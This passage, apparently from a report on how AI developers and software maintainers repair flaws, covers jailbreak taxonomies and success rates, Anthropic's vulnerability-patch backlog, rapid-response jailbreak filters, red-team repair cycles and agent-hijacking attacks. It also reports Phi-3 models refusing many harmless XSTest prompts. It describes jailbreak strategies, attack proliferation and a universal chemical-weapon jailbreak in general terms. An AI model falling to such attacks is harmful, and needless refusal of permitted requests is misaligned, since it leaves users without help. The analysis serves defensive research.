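Expert-guided and random attacks tended to succeed in the same domains. The correlation between the two methods' success rates was 0.93 across ten model-domain pairs (Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each tested in five domains). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than finding new kinds of weakness. But the correlation shows only that the two methods found the same domains weak, and two jailbreaks in one domain can still need different repairs.

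SpaceXAI could settle the question by adding one defence to Grok 4.5 and re-running all 385 jailbreaks, as in the shared-repair test from crash research. For one domain's 72 requests, that would take 27,720 attempts, plus a check on harmless requests. Outsiders such as FAR.AI can't install a defence in Grok 4.5, so FAR.AI's answer is a reasonable inference from the pattern of failures.

### One category for each attack

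Any count by class also depends on how the tester defines the classes. In February 2026, MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, published a taxonomy of attacks in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026). It divides attacks into four families according to how the prompt works. An attack can change the wording of a request, hide it in an encoding or unusual format, openly try to override the model's rules, or rely on how the parts of the prompt fit together. Each family has narrower categories, and every prompt goes into exactly one category, based on its dominant mechanism.

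This rule prevents double counting. Suppose that of ten jailbreaks, six use a false persona, seven hide the request, and three do both. A tester who lists each jailbreak under every technique it uses will have 13 entries, while one who follows the MLCommons rule will have ten.

Maple and colleagues also want the categories to stay stable. When a new kind of attack appears, they add a category without moving older attacks, so that developers can compare results from year to year. Otherwise, an apparent improvement might only reflect a change in what the testers tried.

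The taxonomy doesn't yet cover prompts that mix several techniques with none clearly dominant, which probably include many of FAR.AI's combinations. It also leaves out attacks that take more than one message, as some of FAR.AI's do. The categories add up neatly partly because the hardest cases are missing.

A developer can't infer the number of repairs needed from the number of categories, because the categories describe attacks. One output filter might stop attacks from all four families, and a single category might need several repairs. A developer can assign each jailbreak to one category for published totals but keep the full list of its techniques for planning repairs. FAR.AI uses such lists to compare the success rates of combinations with and without each technique. Some techniques raised the success rate across both vulnerable models and all the domains, while others helped only in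 some cases. A developer could start by defending against the techniques that help attackers in the most cases, then re-test the remaining combinations.

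## Anthropic's vulnerability ledger: the queue for repair

The flaws in this case are programming errors that Anthropic's Claude models found in other people's software, not failures of the models themselves. One example is a missing check that lets a malicious file overwrite a program's memory. The case is useful because Anthropic (2026) publishes a count for every stage between a suspected flaw and a finished repair.

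The counts come from work connected with Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. About 50 partner organisations searched their own software using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic meanwhile scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the slow part was now checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them.

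### From candidate to patch

| Stage | What Anthropic counts | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Distinct crashes or suspected flaws that Claude produced, before any checking | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | Candidates that outside security firms checked | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported | Findings sent to a project's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
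| Acknowledged | Reports to which maintainers responded | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | Reported flaws for which maintainers released a fix | 97 | 629 |

The May counts are in The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. Anthropic often calls reported flaws "disclosed", meaning disclosed to the maintainers (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The public usually learns the details much later.

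Six outside firms review the candidates. They reproduce each problem, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers. By November they had reviewed only 17 per cent of the candidates and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those. At their average pace since May, about 27 a day, reviewing the other 31,590 would take more than three years.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63 per cent) directly to maintainers without this review, and it warns that these may include false reports. Some of the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. In October Anthropic went further with OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans open-source projects that sign up. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the service's reports as unreviewed and generated by a model. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service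 for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this to a shortage of people to validate findings. The service delivers findings faster, but maintainers have to check them as well as make the repairs.

### Twenty-one reports a day and three patches

The two sets of counts are 164 days apart, which gives an average pace for each end of the queue:

new reports per day = (5,087 − 1,596) ÷ 164 ≈ 21

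patches per day = (629 − 97) ÷ 164 ≈ 3.2

On 2 November, 4,458 reported flaws had no recorded patch. If Anthropic reported no more, maintainers patching 3.2 a day would need almost four years to fix them all. The queue is currently growing by 18 flaws a day.

The four years are a rough estimate, for several reasons:

- Many of the reports are recent. Under the policy in force in November, maintainers normally have 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw, and at an even pace about 1,900 of the reports would have been younger than that. The patching rate may rise as those deadlines approach.
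- Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic uses Claude to look for such patches and thinks it misses some, so the real pace is probably higher than 3.2 a day.
- Before the November count, Anthropic removed many reports that duplicated its other findings. The May total probably still included some duplicates, in which case more than 21 new flaws arrived each day. Maintainers also had to read the duplicates.
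- Some reports will never lead to a patch, because they are false or because the maintainers decide the flaw isn't worth fixing. These make the repair queue look longer than it is.

An intermediate count suggests that faster discovery has done little to speed up repair so far. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 26,153 candidates and 421 patches in early September. Claude had therefore added about 30 candidates a day over the summer, and then roughly 200 a day until November, while patches stayed between three and four a day. Some of the autumn's findings may still produce patches, but the share of reports that maintainers answer also fell, from 91 per cent in May to 71 per cent in November.

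### What the 94.2 per cent measures

Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, and doubts Anthropic's validity rate. The ledger is a public list of findings, separate from the dashboard's totals. In September it had more entries marked withdrawn or duplicate than entries marked fixed. By November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), it had 419 withdrawn entries, more than 1,600 duplicates and 217 fixes. Garrity blames the duplicates on delay, since other people can discover and fix the same flaw while a finding waits for months.

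That explanation doesn't fit the ledger's definition of a duplicate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as an entry for the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so a duplicate can describe a real bug. A withdrawn entry may also be real, because Anthropic also withdraws findings that repeat a known issue and entries it has replaced after an edit. These entries are a good reason to distrust Anthropic's earlier totals, but they are weak evidence of how often Claude reports a bug that doesn't exist.

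Anthropic's rate is the share of reviewed findings that an outside firm judged real. It includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers will decline to fix. Anthropic gives priority to the most serious candidates, so the rate may be different for those the firms haven't reviewed. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

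The patch counts also differ, with the ledger marking 217 findings as fixed and the dashboard counting 629. The ledger's labels are probably incomplete. VulnCheck independently traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, although some of those may come from other work. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without the details behind them. Each ledger entry carries a cryptographic fingerprint of the finding, which lets outsiders later check that the published report matches the original but doesn't let them confirm the totals.

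VulnCheck's finding about severity matters more for the order of repairs. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the top two severity levels, while maintainers put 51.3 per cent there. Sorting the queue by Claude's ratings would therefore put nearly everything at the top.

### curl

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it runs in some 30 billion installations. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes the first scan, in May. It produced five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one, at the lowest severity. Three of the others described limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the last was an ordinary bug.

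curl later joined OSS Scanner, and on 5 November it received 45 reported vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports (91 per cent) identified a real problem, which is close to the rate Anthropic's outside firms found. Only 11 per cent identified a vulnerability by curl's standards, which the team had recently tightened. A maintainer can therefore be exasperated even when most reports are valid. Many of the bugs occur only with a combination of options that nobody is likely to use, and Stenberg says users had never run into them.

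The scanner's reports added to many others. Stenberg says that AI tools played a part in all of the hundreds of vulnerability reports curl received in recent months, and that invented reports have almost disappeared since spring. Accurate reports are harder to handle in that the team can't dismiss them. The team considered ignoring all low-severity vulnerabilities, but the rules of the public vulnerability catalogue would then let someone else register them.

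To control the flow of vulnerability reports, curl accepted none in July. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people can help. Attackers can read these reports too, a risk the team accepts only for less serious flaws.

Other maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design patches. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Its policy is now to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch.

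Turning the scanner off could also leave serious flaws undiscovered. In September, before the service's public launch, an Anthropic researcher used it to find one of the worst curl flaws in years. A malicious server could use the flaw to run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file, although Stenberg thinks a successful attack would be very difficult.

### Why Firefox was faster

In a single release of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. It rated 180 of them high severity, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April for flaws from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. That is 14 a day for one product, more than four times the rate of patches Anthropic has recorded across 680 projects.

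Mozilla was searching its own code, so the people who found a flaw could pass it straight to the engineers responsible. It also had enough engineers, and more than 100 people contributed code. Anthropic reports similar speed among business customers, who used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

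It also helped that Mozilla built its search on its existing fuzzing system and required the model to produce a test case that triggered each bug, which filtered out most speculative reports before an engineer saw them. The same pipeline compared new findings with known issues and tracked each bug through to release. Mozilla also saved time on ranking bugs because it generally doesn't try to build a working attack to find out how dangerous each one is. If a memory error produces certain kinds of crash, Mozilla assumes that an attacker could exploit it and moves on to the fix.

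Some of Mozilla's earlier repairs had also removed whole classes of flaw. After several researchers escaped from the browser's protected area by tampering with the same kind of internal object, Mozilla locked those objects by default. The logs of the new search show the model repeatedly trying that route and failing.

But the 271 are only the flaws Mozilla fixed. It hasn't published how many candidates the model produced or how many confirmed flaws were still unfixed, and it expects to find more. Firefox is evidence that a well-staffed team can repair flaws quickly, but it's unclear whether even that team can keep up indefinitely.

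Some open-source projects fix problems quickly. When Stenberg described the batch, within weeks of receiving it, curl's maintainers had already dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems. The average of 3.2 patches a day, calculated from the dashboard's totals, probably combines projects like curl with others where hardly anyone is available to respond. In June, around 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, launched a shared security response team for critical open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). The team addresses the shortage of people more directly than better reports would.

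### Shorter disclosure windows

A disclosure window is the time a finder gives maintainers before publishing a flaw. Secrecy protects users while maintainers work on a patch, and the deadline discourages them from leaving the flaw open indefinitely. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, for flaws reported from January 2027. Maintainers get another 30 days before publication for serious flaws that were already overdue.

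Anthropic reasons that if one model can find a flaw, another will probably find it too. It says such rediscoveries are becoming more common, so keeping a flaw secret for 90 days protects users less than it used to. It also expects models to help write the patches.

The curl flaw from September shows how tight 30 days can be. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, but the fix still reached users 29 days after the report. Most maintainers in the ledger have been much slower. If they don't speed up, Anthropic will publish many unpatched flaws or make many exceptions.

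Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows exceptions to its deadlines. Maintainers who are making progress can get a 14-day extension, and flaws in critical infrastructure or in a shared technical standard can have their own timetable. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the window is seven days. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner.

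### Choosing what to fix first

A team that can't fix everything soon has to choose an order. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple rule for this, often called the cμ rule:

priority = harm per day while the flaw is open ÷ days needed to fix it

Suppose one developer has three flaws to fix, one at a time.

| Flaw | Harm per day | Days to fix | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
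| A | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 15 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The rule gives the order B, C, A. B does harm for 2 days, C for 3 and A for 23, so the total is 60 + 30 + 2,300 = 2,390 units. A team that ranked by harm alone would choose A, B, C. A would then do harm for 20 days, B for 22 and C for 23, for a total of 2,000 + 660 + 230 = 2,890.

The rule works because swapping two neighbouring flaws that are in the wrong order lowers the total harm. Fixing B before A keeps A open for two more days, which adds 200 units of harm, while fixing A before B keeps B open for 20 more days, which adds 600. The rule also favours a repair that stops several flaws, like Mozilla's locked objects, because the team can add up the harm from all of them before dividing by the repair time.

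Estimating the harm is the hard part. A flaw that nobody else knows about does almost no harm until an attacker discovers it, so the team has to multiply the likely damage by the chance of an attack. VulnCheck has seen attackers exploit only 2 of the 442 vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic. A severity level gives neither the likely damage nor the chance of an attack, and the levels Claude assigns are often too high.

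The rule also assumes that harm per day stays constant, but a disclosure deadline can change it. If A's details became public after day 21 and its harm rose to 1,000 units a day, the order B, C, A would cause 4,190 units of harm, while A, B, C would still cause 2,890. In a growing queue, slow repairs may also never begin. If a new flaw like C arrived every day, a developer following the rule would never start on A.

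The most dangerous exception to the rule is a catastrophic flaw. Because the rule minimises total harm, a team following it may leave one flaw open longer to reduce exposure to others. That is a mistake if the flaw could cause irreversible damage on any day it stays open. The team should contain such a flaw at once, for example by switching off the affected feature, even if the permanent repair takes weeks.

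Containment can be worthwhile for less extreme flaws too. Suppose one day's containment work could remove 90 per cent of A's harm. That job would have a priority of 90, far above anything else in the queue, so the developer would do it first, then fix B and C, and then spend 20 days on A's permanent repair. The total harm would be 460 units, less than a fifth of the 2,390 units under the best order without containment.

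## Rapid-response filters: fixing a class of failures from a few examples

Updating a safety classifier is usually the quickest way to contain a flaw in a language model, but a classifier trained on one reported jailbreak may block only that wording. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one or a few examples. They proposed this as an alternative to building a defence that withstands every attack, because attackers had publicly beaten some of the best defences within hours of release.

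### How one example becomes a thousand

A language model summarises the strategy behind a successful jailbreak, then writes a new jailbreak that uses the same strategy to ask for something else. Peng and colleagues call this "jailbreak proliferation". They made 1,000 attempts for each strategy, spread over many harmful requests, so that a filter could learn the strategy rather than the subject of the original request.

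Some of the imitations were poor. In one, a request for a weapon became a request for a device that warns the neighbours of an emergency. A filter trained on such an example learns to block something harmless. The same loss of harmful intent spoiled many of Moshood and colleagues' test prompts.

The researchers compared five ways of using the examples:

- train the classifier further on the imitations and an equal number of harmless requests
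- show the classifier the five stored attacks most similar to each new message
- have a language model write text patterns that match the attacks, much like the rules in an old spam filter
- convert each message into a list of numbers and train a simple statistical classifier on those
- add a reminder to the user's message that steers the model away from harmful answers

### What the benchmark found

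The benchmark used six attack strategies, such as escalating a conversation gradually or encoding the request. Each strategy had one set of attacks for the filters to learn from and two test sets, one with attacks of the same kind and one with an altered version, such as a different encoding. The altered versions simulated an attacker who adapts after being blocked. Each set used different harmful requests. The filters protected GPT-4o and two small open models, all of which started with Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta.

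Training the classifier further worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6 per cent on attacks of the same kind and by 93.6 per cent on altered versions. Text patterns also did well on attacks of the same kind, but their effectiveness fell much more on altered versions, as expected of a method that matches wording.

When the researchers trained the classifier on the original examples alone, attacks succeeded 12 per cent of the time across both kinds of test. With 1,000 attempted imitations per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3 per cent.

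However, the altered versions were set in advance, and nobody attacked the updated filters to look for new weaknesses. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a developer responds may design attacks around it. The method also needs a first example, so the developer must first notice a successful jailbreak. That may be too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, but the increase looked small, and it was smallest with further training of the classifier. The classifier's result is partly by design, because the researchers set its threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been. The harmless requests used in training and testing also both came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap probably helped the classifier. WildChat had also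 been filtered to remove inappropriate content, which probably took out many of the sensitive but legitimate questions that a new filter is most likely to block.

### Updating a filter in production

Later work has tried to automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fixed filter, a version of Llama Guard, blocked 72 per cent of plain harmful requests but only 50, 20 and 12 per cent of the same requests when they were disguised in three unfamiliar ways. The paper's own classifier looks for messages unlike those it was trained on and learns from them. It needed a median of two rounds of adjustment to reach its best protection against a new attack, though the slowest case took 38.

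To check that the classifier hadn't forgotten its earlier training, Yang and colleagues used the F1 score, which falls if a filter either misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones:

precision = harmful requests flagged ÷ all requests flagged

recall = harmful requests flagged ÷ all harmful requests

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The classifier's median score on familiar kinds of request varied by only 0.4 per cent during the updates and was 85 per cent afterwards.

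A detector of unusual messages can't help when a harmful request looks ordinary. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tested AdaptiveGuard on two new kinds of misinformation written as plain text. It flagged nothing as unusual and never adapted.

Ming and colleagues describe the system that Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, has used to update its safety classifier since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training conversations, roughly half of them harmless. When the threat is a new harmful subject, such as help with illegal gambling, all the harmless conversations are about that subject too, so the classifier can't succeed by blocking every mention of gambling.

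| New threat | Harmful requests caught, before and after | Harmless requests flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% → 98.9% | 17.8% → 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 97.4% → 97.7% | 66.9% → 1.7% |

The old classifier already caught nearly all role-play jailbreaks, but it did so by flagging two-thirds of the harmless role-play too. An update can therefore reduce over-blocking if the training data includes enough harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

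An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did the work. These figures exclude the time before anyone notices the threat and the review before release. In about two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, or roughly seven a month, whereas Sangfor's staff had dealt with three or four a month. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models generated poor training data. The system also can't yet handle attacks that develop over several messages.

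### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the filter out. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a slower repair to the model itself, used on Phi-3, a family of small open models, one of which fits on a phone.

In each round of the cycle, engineers collected safety examples, some written to address problems the company's red team had reported. They trained the model on these examples mixed with ordinary ones, then ran benchmarks to choose the best candidates. The red team attacked those candidates, first as an ordinary user who asks directly for something harmful and then as a moderately skilled attacker who uses known jailbreaks. Engineers used the red team's findings to decide what went into the next round's training data. OpenAI later automated much of this loop with GPT-Red.

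After several rounds, the models gave 75 per cent fewer harmful answers, on average, to a set of the red team's prompts. Microsoft concludes that repeated rounds fixed many more problems than a single round of training could. But the same team's findings had shaped the training, so the models may have improved less against unfamiliar attacks. The later Phi-3.5-MoE model still produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech when the red team used role-play over several messages.

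The finished models also refused many harmless requests. XSTest, a public test of excessive caution, contains 250 prompts that a model should answer and 200 that most models should refuse.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

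Phi-3-medium refused five times as many harmless prompts as Llama 3 without refusing more harmful ones. Microsoft says that Llama 3 only slightly outperformed Phi-3-medium, which understates the difference for users. Microsoft gives no XSTest scores from before the cycle, so Phi-3-medium may already have been refusing some of the harmless prompts.

### One business day or several months

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf, within one business day. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found them in July 2025. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonated the user on sites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections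 made the vulnerabilities useless. It then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the whole sequence worked about half the time.

This was probably quick because the attack relied partly on conventional software flaws, and blocking one step is enough to stop the attack, even if an attacker can still sometimes hijack the agent.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. OpenAI gave the testers unusual access, including prototypes, versions of the models without some safeguards, and the private reasoning of its safety monitors. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds of testing.

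UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to product changes, such as closing routes that let harmful material in or out unmoderated. Others led OpenAI to correct its policy enforcement or train its classifiers further. Towards the end, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the tests, and an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned. Protection therefore depends partly on OpenAI acting on those flags before an attacker succeeds.

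The repair times in the two cases can't be compared fairly. The one-day repair fixed a single pair of linked flaws, while the UK work was a long campaign in which each repair led to another search. OpenAI doesn't report how long each of the dozen repairs took, and some may also have taken only a day.

### How to check a repair

A developer should hold back some variants of an attack from training and test the repair on them, preferably along with attacks from another source, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. Ming and colleagues tested their classifier on three published attacks it had not trained on, and its F1 scores were between 92 and 97.

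The test also needs harmless requests, and the choice of requests strongly affects the result:

over-blocking rate = harmless requests blocked ÷ harmless requests tested

Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests a day, of which 10,000 resemble a known attack. An update raises the share of these look-alikes that the filter blocks from 5 to 25 per cent and changes nothing else. The filter now blocks 2,000 more legitimate requests a day, but the over-blocking rate for all requests rises by only 0.2 percentage points. A test on 1,000 ordinary requests would probably miss the change, while a test on 1,000 look-alikes would show about 250 blocks instead of 50. Developers need both rates to see how many people the filter affects and whether most of them belong to one group.

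Old failures need re-testing as well. Software teams call this regression testing, and a regression is something that used to work and no longer does. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures. The team re-runs it whenever the model, the instructions around it or the documents it searches change significantly. *RADE* (2026) adds a simple measure of how much an update has changed:

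drift = requests with a different outcome ÷ requests re-run

If 20 of 1,000 stored requests change from refusal to answer and another 20 change from answer to refusal, the refusal rate stays the same but the drift is 4 per cent. Reviewers then have 40 changes to read, some of which may be improvements. Drift does not count cases where both versions answer but the new answer is worse.

Repeated training runs show why such changes are likely. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared how vulnerable pairs of models were to each of several thousand prompts. For models trained separately with the same recipe, the correlation was 0.85 on one collection of prompts and 0.77 on another (1 would be a perfect match). When the researchers kept the training run the same but changed the safety data, the correlation fell to 0.39 on the first collection but stayed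 high on the second. Most repairs to a model change its safety data, so a developer can't assume that every old jailbreak still fails afterwards.

But old attacks alone are a poor test of a new model. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran an automated attacker against four generations of Google's open Gemma models. New attacks succeeded 21.3 per cent of the time on the first generation, 19.0 per cent on the second, 33.7 per cent on the third and 12.3 per cent on the fourth. Attacks developed against the other generations succeeded on the third only 4.5 to 6.7 per cent of the time, so a developer who replayed old attacks would have missed the increase. The third generation was worse than the second in every run, but the size of the increase is uncertain because Mitra ran the search only three times per model and a second judge confirmed only 74 per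 cent of the harmful answers it checked.

### Regressions in later versions

OpenAI's safety reports give clearer examples, because they compare successive versions of the same product. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), GPT-5.1 Instant, which followed about six weeks later, did slightly worse than the October model in tests of mental health and emotional reliance, but better than the August version.

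The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2026. The table shows the share of unsafe responses in three difficult tests from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update to ChatGPT.

| Version | Self-harm, simulated conversations | Gore | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 18.4% | 18.8% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 16.1% | 39.6% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 14.8% | 20.3% | 1.1% |
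| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 3.3% | 17.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 9.9% | 23.5% | 8.6% |

The June update had cut unsafe responses about self-harm to 3.3 per cent, but the rate tripled with the next model. OpenAI calls the increase statistically significant but saw no such increase when it tried the model with real users. It also applies an extra safeguard outside the model against sexual content. The tests use deliberately hard cases, so these percentages are much higher than the rates in ordinary use.

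A worse score may also come from a mistake in the test. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the share of safe responses in a test of hateful content fell from 94.3 to 86.8 per cent. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. Training the model to raise the score might have taught it to refuse legitimate translations.

The long-term trend is better than these examples suggest. *JailMeter* (2026) re-ran 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 models from Meta and OpenAI and found that the methods were generally less effective on newer models. Developers can improve a model overall and still undo particular repairs.

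Sangfor's system therefore releases an update only if the classifier scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. The system compares each version only with the one before, so the score on an earlier threat could in principle fall by up to five points at every update. This hasn't happened so far. The first threat's score was 96.65 after its own update and 96.24 five updates later, probably because Sangfor retrains the classifier each time on examples of every past threat. A safer rule would also compare each new score with the best earlier score on the same threat.

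### The disagreement about speed

Google's view that jailbreaks need long-term work is also why it does not run a programme for outsiders to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough. Experiments by Peng and colleagues and Sangfor's experience support this, but only where a filter can recognise the class of attack. Anthropic took a similar approach when it added a new classifier for Claude Fable 5.

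Google has a stronger case about the model itself. Phi-3 remained vulnerable to role-play after repeated training, and UK AISI could still break OpenAI's safeguards after months of repairs. Davies reports that the institute's testers took about five hours to find jailbreaks for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and attributes such gains in robustness to engineering investment.

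Reports are still worth accepting when a permanent fix is slow, because a developer can use them to update a filter in the meantime. Google relies on feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found no way to describe a jailbreak method and no guarantee of a response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to collect such reports and publish how long each developer takes to fix the problems.

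## IBM and OpenBSD: measuring whether repair makes a product more reliable

Published repair times would show how quickly developers close reports, but a developer can close hundreds of reports while its product keeps failing about as often. Users need reliability growth, which is the fall in a product's failure rate as developers find and fix its flaws. Software engineers have tried to measure it since the late 1960s, and one of their best data sets, from IBM, shows that most repairs do little to reduce failures.

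### Flaws that fail once in 5,000 years

In 1984, Ed Adams of IBM published a study of several years of failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprints his figures, which group the flaws by how long a typical user would run the software before each one caused a failure.

| Years of use per failure, for each flaw | Share of flaws | Share of the failures users see |
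|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

Suppose a product has 1,000 flaws in these proportions. Dividing the number of flaws in each row by the years per failure and adding up the rows gives 8.4 failures per year of use. Fixing the 616 flaws that cause failures least often would lower the rate only to 8.2, while fixing the 14 that cause them most often would lower it to 3.9. The proportions hardly varied between products, and the group with the rarest failures made up between 31 and 34 per cent of the flaws in each of the nine.

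Some repairs probably made the product less reliable. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most failures to a mistake made while fixing an earlier one. Fixing a flaw from the top row prevents 0.0002 failures a year. If just one such repair in 100 introduced a flaw from the bottom row, the repairs would on average cause about 30 times as many failures as they prevented.

Few other data sets allow this calculation, because most record faults but not how much people used the software. IBM had usage figures because it charged customers by machine usage, according to *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers. The post also calls the data set tiny.

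Cobb and Mills concluded that testers should draw their tests at random from expected use. Such tests find each flaw about as often as users would, so the ones users would hit most often turn up first. Cobb and Mills calculated that this improves reliability 21 times as fast as trying to test every path through the program. They were promoting a development method built on this kind of testing, but the advantage follows from Adams's figures.

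To test this way, developers need an operational profile, which records how often each kind of input occurs in real use. With it they can work out the failure rate:

failures per day = uses per day × chance of failure per use, added up over all kinds of input

Suppose people ask a chatbot one kind of ordinary question a million times a day, and it fails once in 100,000. Attackers also try a jailbreak 20 times a day, and it works half the time. The question and the jailbreak each cause ten failures a day. An automated attacker would find the jailbreak quickly but might never find the ordinary failure, so its success rate is a poor measure of how often users have trouble. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats operational profiles as equally fundamental for language models and other software, but leaves estimating them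 from usage data to other research.

Adams counted every failure equally, so the figures can't justify ignoring a rare flaw whose failures are dangerous. A flaw that causes a failure once every 5,000 years for each user would still cause about 200 failures a year among a million users.

### 78 flaws found, 70 still live

Reliability growth models predict how quickly testers will find flaws and how many are left. The simplest widely used one is the Goel–Okumoto model. It assumes that a product starts with a fixed number of flaws and that each undiscovered flaw has the same chance of turning up on any day:

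new flaws per day = b × (a − m(t))

Here *a* is the number of flaws at the start, *b* is the daily discovery rate for each remaining flaw, and *m(t)* is the expected number found after *t* days. The undiscovered flaws shrink by the same proportion every day, like a radioactive material, so *a*e^(−*bt*) of them remain after *t* days. The rest have turned up:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

With 100 flaws and *b* = 0.05, an attacker finds about 5 on the first day. After 30 days it has found 78, since e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, and is finding the remaining 22 at a rate of 1.1 a day. These figures are averages, because the model treats discoveries as random events around what a National Academies chapter on reliability calls the "mean value function". At 1.1 a day, about one day in three would bring no new flaws, so a single quiet day doesn't mean that the flaws have run out.

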